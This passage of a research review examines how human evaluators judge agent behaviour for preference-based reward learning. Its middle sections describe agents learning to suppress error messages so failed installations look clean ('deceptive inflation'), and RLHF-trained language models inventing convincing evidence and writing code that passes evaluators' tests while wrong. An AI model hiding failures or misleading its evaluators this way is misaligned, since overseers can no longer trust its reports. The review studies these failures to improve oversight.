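Partial return and regret both give every step in a segment equal weight. Bewley and Lecue doubt that people do this when they watch a recording. They point to the *peak-end rule*, a finding from psychology that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moments. Several methods allow for this kind of judgement by giving each step its own weight:

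$$\sum_{t} w_t\, r_t$$

Suppose one clip has rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a second has them in reverse order. Both add up to 6, so the ordinary formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the rewards are instead weighted by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in order, the first clip scores 1 and the second scores 2, and the probability of choosing the second is 0.73.

*Preference Transformer* learns the weights from people's answers and lets the reward at each step depend on everything that has happened so far in the clip. In the maze task, the learned weights rose sharply when the four-legged robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. These peaks may or may not match the moments that the human evaluators cared about, because the weights are whatever helped a neural network to fit their choices, and nobody measured where the evaluators were looking.

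The training results don't settle the matter either. In the mazes, a comparison model that used history but weighted every step equally scored 24, barely above the standard model's 20 and far below *Preference Transformer*'s 49. The gap between the two models that used history could be due to *Preference Transformer*'s unequal weights, but they also had different kinds of neural network. *Preference Transformer* did well on synthetic labels too, even though the program that produced them weighted every step equally. Some of its success with human labels may therefore come from a better network.

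*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same weighted sum and also cites research on memorable moments. However, it weights steps by their resemblance to what an expert would do, which may have little to do with what an evaluator noticed.

Sometimes an earlier event changes what a later one is worth. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) use the example of an agent that has to collect a key before it enters a treasure zone, in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. The treasure is worth something only if the agent has the key. A viewer remembers whether the agent has it. If people approve of a position in one clip and not in another for this reason, a reward model that receives only the agent's current position has to treat the difference as noise.

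Early and colleagues solve this by giving the reward model a memory that it updates at every step. They suggest that the same memory could capture a viewer's mood or biases, but they tested it only on synthetic labels, which were total scores for whole trajectories instead of comparisons. *Preference Transformer* reports a similar case with human labels, in which 300 comparisons were used to teach the Hopper a double backflip. The task requires counting rotations, and a model without any history failed at it.

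The best human evidence for unequal weighting comes from Vestergaard and Schultz's *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* (2015), in which they showed men two streams of virtual coins of different sizes and asked which they wanted. The coins appeared at about three per second, too fast to add up, and the men never saw a total. When both streams contained the same coins, eight participants chose the one whose coins got larger as it went on 78% of the time.

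This preference could cost people money. In another group of 32 participants, one stream always lacked some of the coins in the other. Participants chose the poorer stream 13% of the time when its coins mostly shrank, and 29% when its coins mostly grew and those in the richer stream shrank. Vestergaard and Schultz explain this with a running total that leaks, so earlier coins gradually count for less. Eight of the 32 showed no leak. For the other 24, the leak's time constant averaged about 12 seconds but varied widely.

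With a leak of that size, a reward seen $t$ seconds before the end keeps about $e^{-t/12}$ of its weight. The opening of a 1.5-second clip would keep 88%, so recency would hardly matter in the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues. The opening of an eight-second robot-arm attempt would keep about half its weight, and that of a one-minute recording less than 1%. Nobody has measured the leak for videos of agents, where a fall may be far more memorable than a small coin.

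In the experiment in *Peak-at-end rule*, people who estimated the average of a stream of values gave unusual values less weight than ordinary ones early in the stream, and more weight near the end. If the same applies to robot videos, a collision just before the end would count for more than an identical collision at the start.

Most research on the peak-end rule is about people's own feelings. *From Experience to Memory* describes the original 1993 study, in which people moved a slider to show how they felt during short film clips and then rated each clip as a whole. The best predictor of the overall rating was a weighted average of their feelings at the most extreme moment and during the final moments. But the rule seems to depend on strong feelings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* contrasts painful medical procedures with ordinary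 days. When people judged a whole day, the best predictor was the average of their feelings, weighted by duration, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Watching a robot move cans is probably more like an ordinary day than a painful procedure.

One experiment did use videos of robots. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), people watched a scenario with either a positive or a negative peak and ending, and said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of the robots. The average was 512 yen after the positive version and 409 after the negative one. This is only indirect evidence, because generosity towards a robot is not a judgement of how well it behaved.

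*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) predicts that the beginning and end of a conversation with a language model have extra influence on how people judge the whole. It draws on older psychological research in which recent information had more influence when people answered immediately. Evaluators of clips usually answer within seconds, so the end of a clip may have extra influence on their judgments.

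Recency is hard to separate from regret, because both predict that people will like a good ending. Suppose one robot stumbles early and recovers, while another walks well and then stumbles just before the clip stops. A viewer may prefer the first because the early stumble has faded from memory, or because the first robot is now upright and the second is about to fall. People gave little weight to starting positions in the delivery game, which could also have either explanation, although three moves leave little time to forget anything. The coin experiment avoids the problem because the last coin has no effect on what happens next. An equivalent test with robots would need pairs of recordings that begin in the same state, run until the task is over, and have the same total reward but mistakes at different times.

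## Does it help to show the numbers, train evaluators or change the question?

When people's answers don't fit the formula that a learning program assumes, researchers can look for a better formula or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach in a series of experiments based on the delivery game. In one experiment, some evaluators saw the reward totals and others didn't, which directly tests the effect of hiding them.

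### Showing the totals

Everyone in that experiment first learned the scoring rule by playing. During practice, the screen showed the score so far, the best score possible from the start and the "opportunity cost" of the player's moves, another name for regret. Participants then judged 35 to 50 pairs of short routes by answering "Which shows better behavior?" A control group of 42 saw only the routes. Another 39 people also saw each route's partial return, and 43 others saw each route's regret and the two figures used to calculate it. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers.

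All three groups knew the goal and had passed a test on the rules, so the display only saved people calculation. People in the control group had to add up both routes themselves and, to judge regret, work out the best way to continue from where each van stopped.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used two measures of how closely the answers followed a formula. The simpler one is the share of answers that pick the route with the higher partial return or the lower regret, depending on the formula. The other, cross-entropy loss, depends on the probability the formula assigns to each answer. Multiplying every reward by ten pushes those probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 without changing which route is best, so the researchers tried a range of multipliers and kept the one with the lowest loss.

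With partial return on the screen, 75.3% of answers matched it, compared with 48.6% in the control group. With regret on the screen, 75.8% matched it, compared with 55.9%. The loss also fell significantly in both cases.

The researchers then split each group's answers into training sets of various sizes and fitted a reward to each set. They called the resulting behaviour near-optimal if it closed more than 90% of the gap between random and perfect driving. Labels from people who saw partial returns produced near-optimal behaviour more often than control labels at every size except the largest, where the two were level. Labels from people who saw regret had a similar advantage.

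Hiding the totals therefore seems to change people's answers even when they know exactly how the scoring works. But the control group's answers fitted regret better than partial return, and the researchers had deliberately included pairs on which the two disagree, so the group didn't necessarily get half the pairs wrong. Even with a total on the screen, about a quarter of answers went against it, perhaps because people thought something else mattered more.

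The groups also judged different mixtures of pairs. After the main round, the researchers collected extra pairs in which one route ends early, at the destination or at a sheep. These made up 46% of all pairs for the partial-return group and 41% for the regret group, but 21% for the control group. They are probably easy to judge, because fifty dollars is usually at stake. If the match figures include them, the mixture could explain part of the gap. Giving the control group the same mixture would raise its match to at most about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret, leaving a gap of nine or ten points in each case. The better learned rewards are weaker evidence, because the partial-return formula needs these early-ending pairs to learn a usable reward.

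Since real projects have no known reward function to calculate totals from, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the display only as a proof of concept.

### Training people to follow a formula

In the next experiment, groups of ten judged 50 pairs each with no totals on the screen. One group had learned to calculate partial return, under the name "score so far". Another had learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. (Both routes in a pair started from the same place, so the one with the higher possible final score always had the lower regret.)

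The trainees calculated these figures for several routes, with feedback, and then judged three sets of six practice pairs. They also learned what to ignore, which for the partial-return group included how much a van looked likely to score later. In the real task, the trained groups were asked which path had the higher score, using the type of score they had learned, while a control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of training and wording.

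A follow-up experiment tested whether the training carries over to a new task. New groups of ten received the same training in the delivery game, then learned a spaceship game with different rewards and judged pairs from it.

| Trained to follow | Judged pairs from | Match, control | Match, trained | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Regret | Same game | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
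| Partial return | New game | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Regret | New game | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |

The last column compares how often the trained and control groups' labels led to near-optimal behaviour. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

The answers of people trained on partial return fitted the regret formula worse than the control group's did. This suggests that the training did more than teach people the rules of the game, since a better grasp of the rules should have made their answers fit both formulas better.

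Training people to follow partial return in the same game made their answers fit the formula much better, but the reward learned from those answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of pairs. Knox and colleagues had shown that answers about routes of equal length can't be used to tell whether each move should gain or lose reward, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a route that ended early. To test their explanation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one van reaches the destination and the other is still driving. Near-optimal behaviour then became more common for every group.

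That explains why the partial-return formula also did poorly on the control group's labels, but not why it did worse on the trained group's. Untrained people probably give a van credit for heading towards its destination, which helps the formula steer the van even though it wrongly counts that credit as reward. The trained group had learned to leave that information out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that with larger training sets, the partial-return formula worked best on labels from people trained to follow regret. Those labels were more useful even though they broke the formula's assumption, so getting people's labels to fit a formula better is not enough to show that an intervention works.

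Regret training had no effect on how people judged the new game. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. On seven-point scales, people with regret training rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for people with partial-return training. They rated their ability to work out the measure they had learned at 4.6, compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant. But 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, and the researchers did not measure cognitive load with a second task. They also note that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, so there was less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

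Ten people per group is very few, and the comprehension and attention checks removed people unevenly. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining people may therefore have differed in more than their training. Training also roughly doubled the length of a session.

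### Changing only the question

Changing the question takes no extra time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine people the same pairs and introduction to the delivery game, and changed only the wording of the question. They then repeated the experiment with groups of ten in a version of the town with tunnels, where a van that enters one tunnel comes out of a random tunnel. The control question was again "Which path do you prefer?"

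| Question | Town | Intended to encourage | Match, control | Match, new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Ordinary | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Ordinary | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |

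*Change in expected return* is the reward collected in the segment plus any improvement in the van's expected future reward, including improvements due to luck. It equals regret with the sign reversed when nothing is random, but in the town with tunnels it favours a van that took a foolish gamble and won.

Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect on the match it was meant to improve. Asking which path people would prefer to start with moved their answers significantly towards regret, which wasn't the intention. These questions therefore did not reliably switch people between judging the decision and judging its outcome, although Knox and colleagues had suspected that a question could. The researchers had chosen the main experiment's wordings by voting among themselves, so other wordings may work better.

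In the ordinary town, the question about decision-making led to better learned rewards than the control question, although the share of answers that matched regret didn't rise. The same happened with regret training in the spaceship game. The labels may have improved in a way that these measures don't capture, but the results could also be due to chance, because the groups had only nine or ten people.

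Other projects word the question differently, but don't test the wordings against each other. Yuan and colleagues asked workers which video was "more helpful for achieving the goal of the agent". That wording encourages people to consider where the behaviour is leading.

### Does steering contaminate the answers?

If researchers tell people how to judge, the answers may no longer reflect people's own preferences. If people often form their preferences while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a question about immediate outcomes could shape what they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods leave the person's underlying reward function alone and change only how the person turns it into an answer. They also argue that every interface influences people, which would include one that asks the plain question.

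The reply is convincing for the delivery game, because the researchers taught everyone the rewards and a coin is worth a dollar whichever question people answer. It is less convincing for a task with no set reward, such as a backflip, because an evaluator who works out what they value while watching might settle on different values if the question draws attention to immediate outcomes. None of these experiments can rule that out, because they all used rewards that people had just learned. Researchers could test it by steering two groups differently on a task with no set reward and then asking both groups the same direct questions, such as how many seconds of delay are as bad as one collision. If the groups gave different answers, the steering would have changed what people value.

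Some trained evaluators also doubted the rule they were following. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better. In the same game, those trained on partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Many of the partial-return labels therefore probably record a calculation that people made on request. That is fine if the learning program treats the labels as calculations, but reusing them later as a record of what people wanted would be misleading.

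The researchers suggest that projects could deliberately collect both kinds of label. A program could then learn, for example, that winning a lottery is better than losing and that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### Letting people skip a pair

Rewording the question won't help an evaluator who can't see a difference between two clips. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) ran into this problem in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* when they moved from synthetic labels to real people. Their method first trains a reward model on earlier tasks, so a new task needs about a hundred answers instead of thousands. Like Christiano and colleagues, they selected pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed, but these pairs often looked identical to people. They therefore let people skip pairs and showed them more pairs chosen at random.

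Only four real people used the skip option. One was an expert who labelled four tasks, and the other three, who also knew robot learning, labelled one task each. The expert didn't need to skip often. In the two hardest tasks, closing a door and closing a window, the expert skipped fewer pairs and matched the hidden reward more often with the pretrained reward model than with a method that started from scratch. Hejna and Sadigh think this was because the pretrained model led the robot to handle objects, which made its behaviours easier to tell apart. The experiment had no comparison group without the skip option, so it can't show how much the option helped.

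*DAPPER* (2025) gives a better idea of how many errors skipping could prevent. The researchers had defined a target, so each pair of behaviours that people compared had a correct answer. When the two behaviours were very similar, people called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. On the pairs they did judge, their accuracy was above 80% at every level of similarity and reached 100% once the behaviours were different enough. If people had to choose on every very similar pair, guessed on the 60% they couldn't distinguish and were right on 80% of the rest, their accuracy on those pairs would be only 62% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8).

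Unlike a pair marked equal, a skipped pair has no effect on the reward model. Yuan and colleagues told workers to choose "equal" if the clips were similar, but also allowed it when they couldn't decide. If workers mark two confusing clips equal when one is actually much better, the model is trained on a false label. But skipping throws away useful information if the clips really are equally good. Offering both options avoids these problems, provided that people use them as intended.

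### Asking which moments mattered

*Tell me why* also changes the query by having evaluators mark the steps that mattered. The program estimates which steps most affect its reward model's predictions by slightly altering the recorded states and actions and measuring how much the predicted reward changes. Training penalises the model when these steps differ from the evaluator's marks. Another penalty encourages it to rely on only a few steps, since human explanations usually mention only a few.

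The tests used 700 comparisons for each of three simulated walking robots. Average performance was higher for all three robots with the marks, but the improvement was clear only for the one-legged Hopper. Robots trained without the marks eventually caught up.

A program produced the marks by analysing which steps mattered to an agent that had already learned the task. A person watching a robot fall might mark the fall itself, while the program might mark a small error half a second earlier. The experiment therefore shows that good marks can speed up learning, but not that people can provide them.

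*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly adds reasons to the training labels. Three people then compared the trained agents' behaviour without knowing which agent was which or seeing any reward values. Adding reasons raised the share of comparisons an agent won from 33% to 65% at one setting and from 23% to 67% at another. But with regularisation, an extra penalty that restricts what the reward model can learn, agents won 68% and 82% of comparisons at the two settings without reasons, and 67% and 80% with them. Reasons may therefore add little when the reward model is already regularised.

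### Choosing questions that people can answer

A program can try to avoid asking about hard pairs, instead of letting people skip them. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast its owner would like it to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. A program that tries to halve the range of possibilities will ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This question would be efficient if the owner could tell the two speeds apart.

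Bıyık and colleagues criticise a common selection method called volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. A question with two options scores highest when every candidate gives each option a probability of one half. Showing the same trajectory twice meets that condition. They prove that no question scores higher than this useless one, so the method works in practice only because its search usually settles on a different question.

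Their alternative chooses the question with the largest information gain,

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big]$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits and ω stands for what the person might want. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possibilities.

Suppose the owner is equally likely to prefer fast or slow movement. If the robot asks them to compare speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, but the owner's choice is also close to a coin toss, so the gain is almost zero. If the speeds are 2 and 8, and the owner chooses the one closer to their taste 90% of the time, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit but the owner's is only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

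Fifteen people tested this method by answering questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the final behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. Before starting, all participants ranked the features of the task, such as speed, to help them answer consistently. This may have made their answers steadier than usual under both methods.

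Bıyık and colleagues tested two other ideas only in simulation. One was an "About Equal" button. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers with the button, but the formula that generated their answers largely guaranteed this by moving some choices on close pairs to the new option. The other was to stop asking questions when the expected information no longer justifies the person's time. This rule requires someone to decide how many bits of information justify asking a question.

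Another problem with information gain is that it predicts a question will be easy when the two options differ a lot in reward for the person, even if the person can't see the difference. For example, a robot's grip could be firm in one clip and dangerously loose in the other, but the two videos could look identical. *SENIOR* (2025) instead selects clips whose movements are visibly different, and *CLARIFY* (2025) uses earlier answers to learn which kinds of pairs people can distinguish. The human results in *DAPPER* support the idea behind both, since people judged more accurately when the behaviours differed more.

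Even so, the easiest pairs aren't always the most useful, as Metcalf and colleagues found when they kept only the pairs that people agreed on most. Tests with synthetic labels can also make difficult pairs look more useful than they are. In Hejna and Sadigh's synthetic tests, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. But when people later labelled pairs chosen the same way, they often couldn't tell the clips apart.

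## What do evaluators miss when behaviour is long or only partly visible?

An evaluator who can't see any difference between two clips can skip the pair. A misleading difference is worse, because the evaluator answers confidently.

Sometimes the recording leaves out the deciding fact, such as the gripper's force in Lyu and colleagues' robot-arm videos. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2017 case in which a simulated robot hand moved between the camera and an object, and evaluators thought it was grasping the object. In other cases the recording shows the fact but the evaluator overlooks it, as one of Lyu and colleagues' participants did with a slight bump. A record can also contain everything the evaluator needs but take too long to check, which is a common problem with AI agents that leave thousands of lines of logs.

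More care would help evaluators judge the bump, and more time would help them judge the log. With the robot hand, they would still have to guess what the camera didn't capture.

### What training favours when evaluators have to guess

Lang and colleagues worked out what a learning program does with such guesses. Several different runs $s$ could have produced the record $o$ that the evaluator sees. Let $B(s \mid o)$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to each of them, and $G(s)$ the total reward of that run. The evaluator then judges the record by its expected return,

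$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

and chooses between two records by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

Suppose an agent has to install a program, and a working installation is worth 3 and a failed one 0. In run A, the installation fails, but the log is clean because the agent suppressed the error messages. In run B, the installation works, but the log contains a warning.

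| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Failed | Worked |
| What the log shows | Nothing unusual | A warning |
| True return | 0 | 3 |
| Evaluator's estimate of the chance that it worked | 90% | 40% |
| Expected return | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The evaluator prefers the failed run with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. If they could see what happened, the probability would be about 0.05. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.82. A reward model trained on these labels gives clean logs higher reward, and the agent learns to produce them.

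The evaluator's estimates may even have been accurate to begin with. Perhaps nine in ten clean logs really did follow a working installation before training taught the agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the evaluator always knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic. (Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without watching anything.)

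In their own example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a program that needs those drivers. The total reward is 11 if both installations work, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, and −4 if CUDA visibly fails. If CUDA fails and the agent hides the error, the total is −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. A log that shows the drivers and nothing else could mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. An evaluator who gives concealment a probability of p values that log at

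$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\,(-4-r) = 1 - p\,(5+r)$$

This is higher than −4 whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, a hidden failure looks better than an open one as long as the evaluator thinks the chance of concealment is below 50%. If r is 0, it looks better unless the evaluator is certain of concealment. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on choices from a simulated evaluator, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the predicted point.

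An evaluator who suspects hidden failures may also prefer the wrong behaviour. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that a silent agent did nothing, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the agent gives up real reward so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. They call the hidden failure *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gets a better rating by making the evaluator overestimate it. They prove that when no truly best policy looks best to the evaluator, a trained policy that does look best must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same record.

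Training could partly correct for an evaluator's beliefs if they were known exactly, but in practice nobody has that information. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a version that used the exact beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. If a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, people's choices can reveal only the average value of the two cases, and a reward model could still wrongly assign a high value to hiding errors.

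People don't calculate expected returns either. Lang and colleagues assume that they do, but regard this as optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. Their result describes what unlimited comparisons would favour, so it doesn't show how often real training reaches that outcome. They also assume that the agent doesn't write the record itself, but many current agents do, adding a commentary to each action and a summary at the end, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes.

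### An early test with language models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get worse at judging a language model after it has been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. The question was about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and evaluators could see the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. Another ten evaluators, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators judged one model output at a time rather than comparing two.

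The answering model was trained twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests that people wrote.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
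|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The evaluators kept up their effort, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds instead of 540). The trained answering model invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

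Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no passage, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The answering model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance.

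The critics repeated only one of the three settings, without the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues reply in the critics' longer post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software. They add that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

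The human error rates are still valid measurements of how people judged those particular outputs. They are poor evidence that ordinary training makes outputs misleading, because this training rewarded arguments that nobody had checked against the text. Lang and colleagues describe a similar situation, but here the experimenters created it themselves. The dispute has less effect on the error rates from before training, which were already high. Given the passage, three minutes and two possible answers, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong half the time.

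### Do people agree about what an agent did?

Researchers now often ask people to judge records of language-model agents that use computers or write code. These records usually contain screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts judged 1,302 attempts at website tasks, and a second expert checked one agent's attempts on one set of tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers phone tasks, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers long tasks across several desktop applications. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two specialists decided whether every step of a computer-using agent's attempt was safe.

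| Study | Question about each attempt | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Did it succeed? | 89.3% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did it succeed? | 88.4% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Did it complete the whole task? | 89.2–98.6%, depending on the agent |
| *LPS-Bench* | Was every step safe? | 97.2% |

All four rows are for verdicts on a single attempt, so they can't be compared directly with agreement about which of two clips is better. Chance also explains part of the agreement in the highest figures. For the agent with 98.6% agreement, kappa was 0.86, which implies that two people would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance. Chance agreement was this high because nearly all the attempts got the same verdict.

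The experts in Lù and colleagues' study agreed with each other much more than with the official scoring rules, which passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts called successful. One rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a correct sentence about the national park closest to Portland, Maine. Anyone using those rules as a hidden reward would have counted many sound human verdicts as errors.

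People agree much less about where an attempt went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators with degrees in computer science looked for the step that caused each failure. Two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators classified how 50 unsafe attempts had failed, and matched the final audited label 60 to 72% of the time. Judging a step that someone else has picked out seems easier. Three annotators who labelled individual actions for *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.84, after a colleague had removed uninformative steps such as waiting. Asking evaluators to mark the moments that mattered may therefore work less well for long records than for a short clip of a robot falling over.

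### How many errors do people catch?

Two people who both miss a mistake will agree with each other, so agreement is weak evidence that evaluators catch errors that are hard to see. Some studies have tested evaluators on agents' work that the researchers knew to be wrong, and the results are much less reassuring.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping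 cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed this error, because the log itself was wrong.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary, and could also open the full record. They accepted correct answers 83 to 100% of the time, depending on the summary. They recognised incorrect answers only 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a linked explanation and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which could explain this order. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy. On average they spent between six and a half and nine minutes on each answer, including time spent thinking aloud.

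For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that passed the on-screen checks, though they had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

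Participants readily noticed a fault when the checks failed, but a passed check removed the reason to look further, much as the clean log did in the earlier example. Extra vigilance after a visible failure also seemed to wear off quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, which is a very small sample.

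Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Also, these participants were judging the agent's code more than a record of its actions.

### How long does a proper check take?

Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewing errors that a language model had flagged in agents' records took about 20 minutes per record for one set of tasks and 30 for another that involved code. If comparing two such records took 40 minutes, the 5,500 comparisons behind one Atari game would take about 3,700 hours instead of five. This estimate is rough, because someone who only has to pick the better attempt could stop once one had clearly failed.

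Better displays can shorten the work. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that people answered questions about excerpts from coding sessions in 44 seconds with a visual summary and 100 seconds with the ordinary log. But a summary can only help with what it includes. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a diagram of an agent's steps gave clearer help with errors that were visible in the structure of the workflow. That structure didn't show that the agent had treated a fictional place on someone's CV as a real location in Europe. Without such help, people don't review everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which seventeen developers described spot-checking and relying on rules of thumb.

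### What is known about choosing between two records

Almost all of this evidence is about verdicts rather than pairwise comparisons. The closest thing to a pairwise test is *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), in which two annotators independently chose the better of two agents' attempts and agreed with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task. Language models had already scored the attempts, and the researchers had kept only pairs where a second automatic comparison confirmed the first. That probably removed many close calls, so agreement on ordinary pairs could be much lower.

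In larger collections of pairwise choices, people compared finished products. The 6,858 votes in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) came from users who tried out two websites that agents had built. Six reviewers of agent-made games in *GAMEGO* (2026) agreed on 82 to 85% of their choices, while annotators of AI-made scientific figures in *ReFigBench* (2026) agreed on only 59%. None of these votes would reveal harm done along the way, such as an agent deleting someone's files while building the better-looking website.

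There seems to be no published study in which people chose between two full records of computer-using agents and the researchers knew which attempt was really better. Nor does anyone seem to have shown people the same pair of records twice. The verdicts allow a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose one attempt succeeded and the other failed, and the evaluator judges each separately, picks the one that seems successful and guesses if both get the same verdict. If $a$ is the chance of recognising a success and $b$ the chance of recognising a failure, the chance of picking the right one is

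$$ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Averaged over the three kinds of summary that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, $a$ was about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.52, which gives 72%. Evaluators might do better in real comparisons, because if two agents report different prices for the same aquarium ticket, at least one must be wrong, and the evaluator can see what to check. They could also do worse if the failed attempt has the cleaner log.

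## How are human errors represented mathematically?

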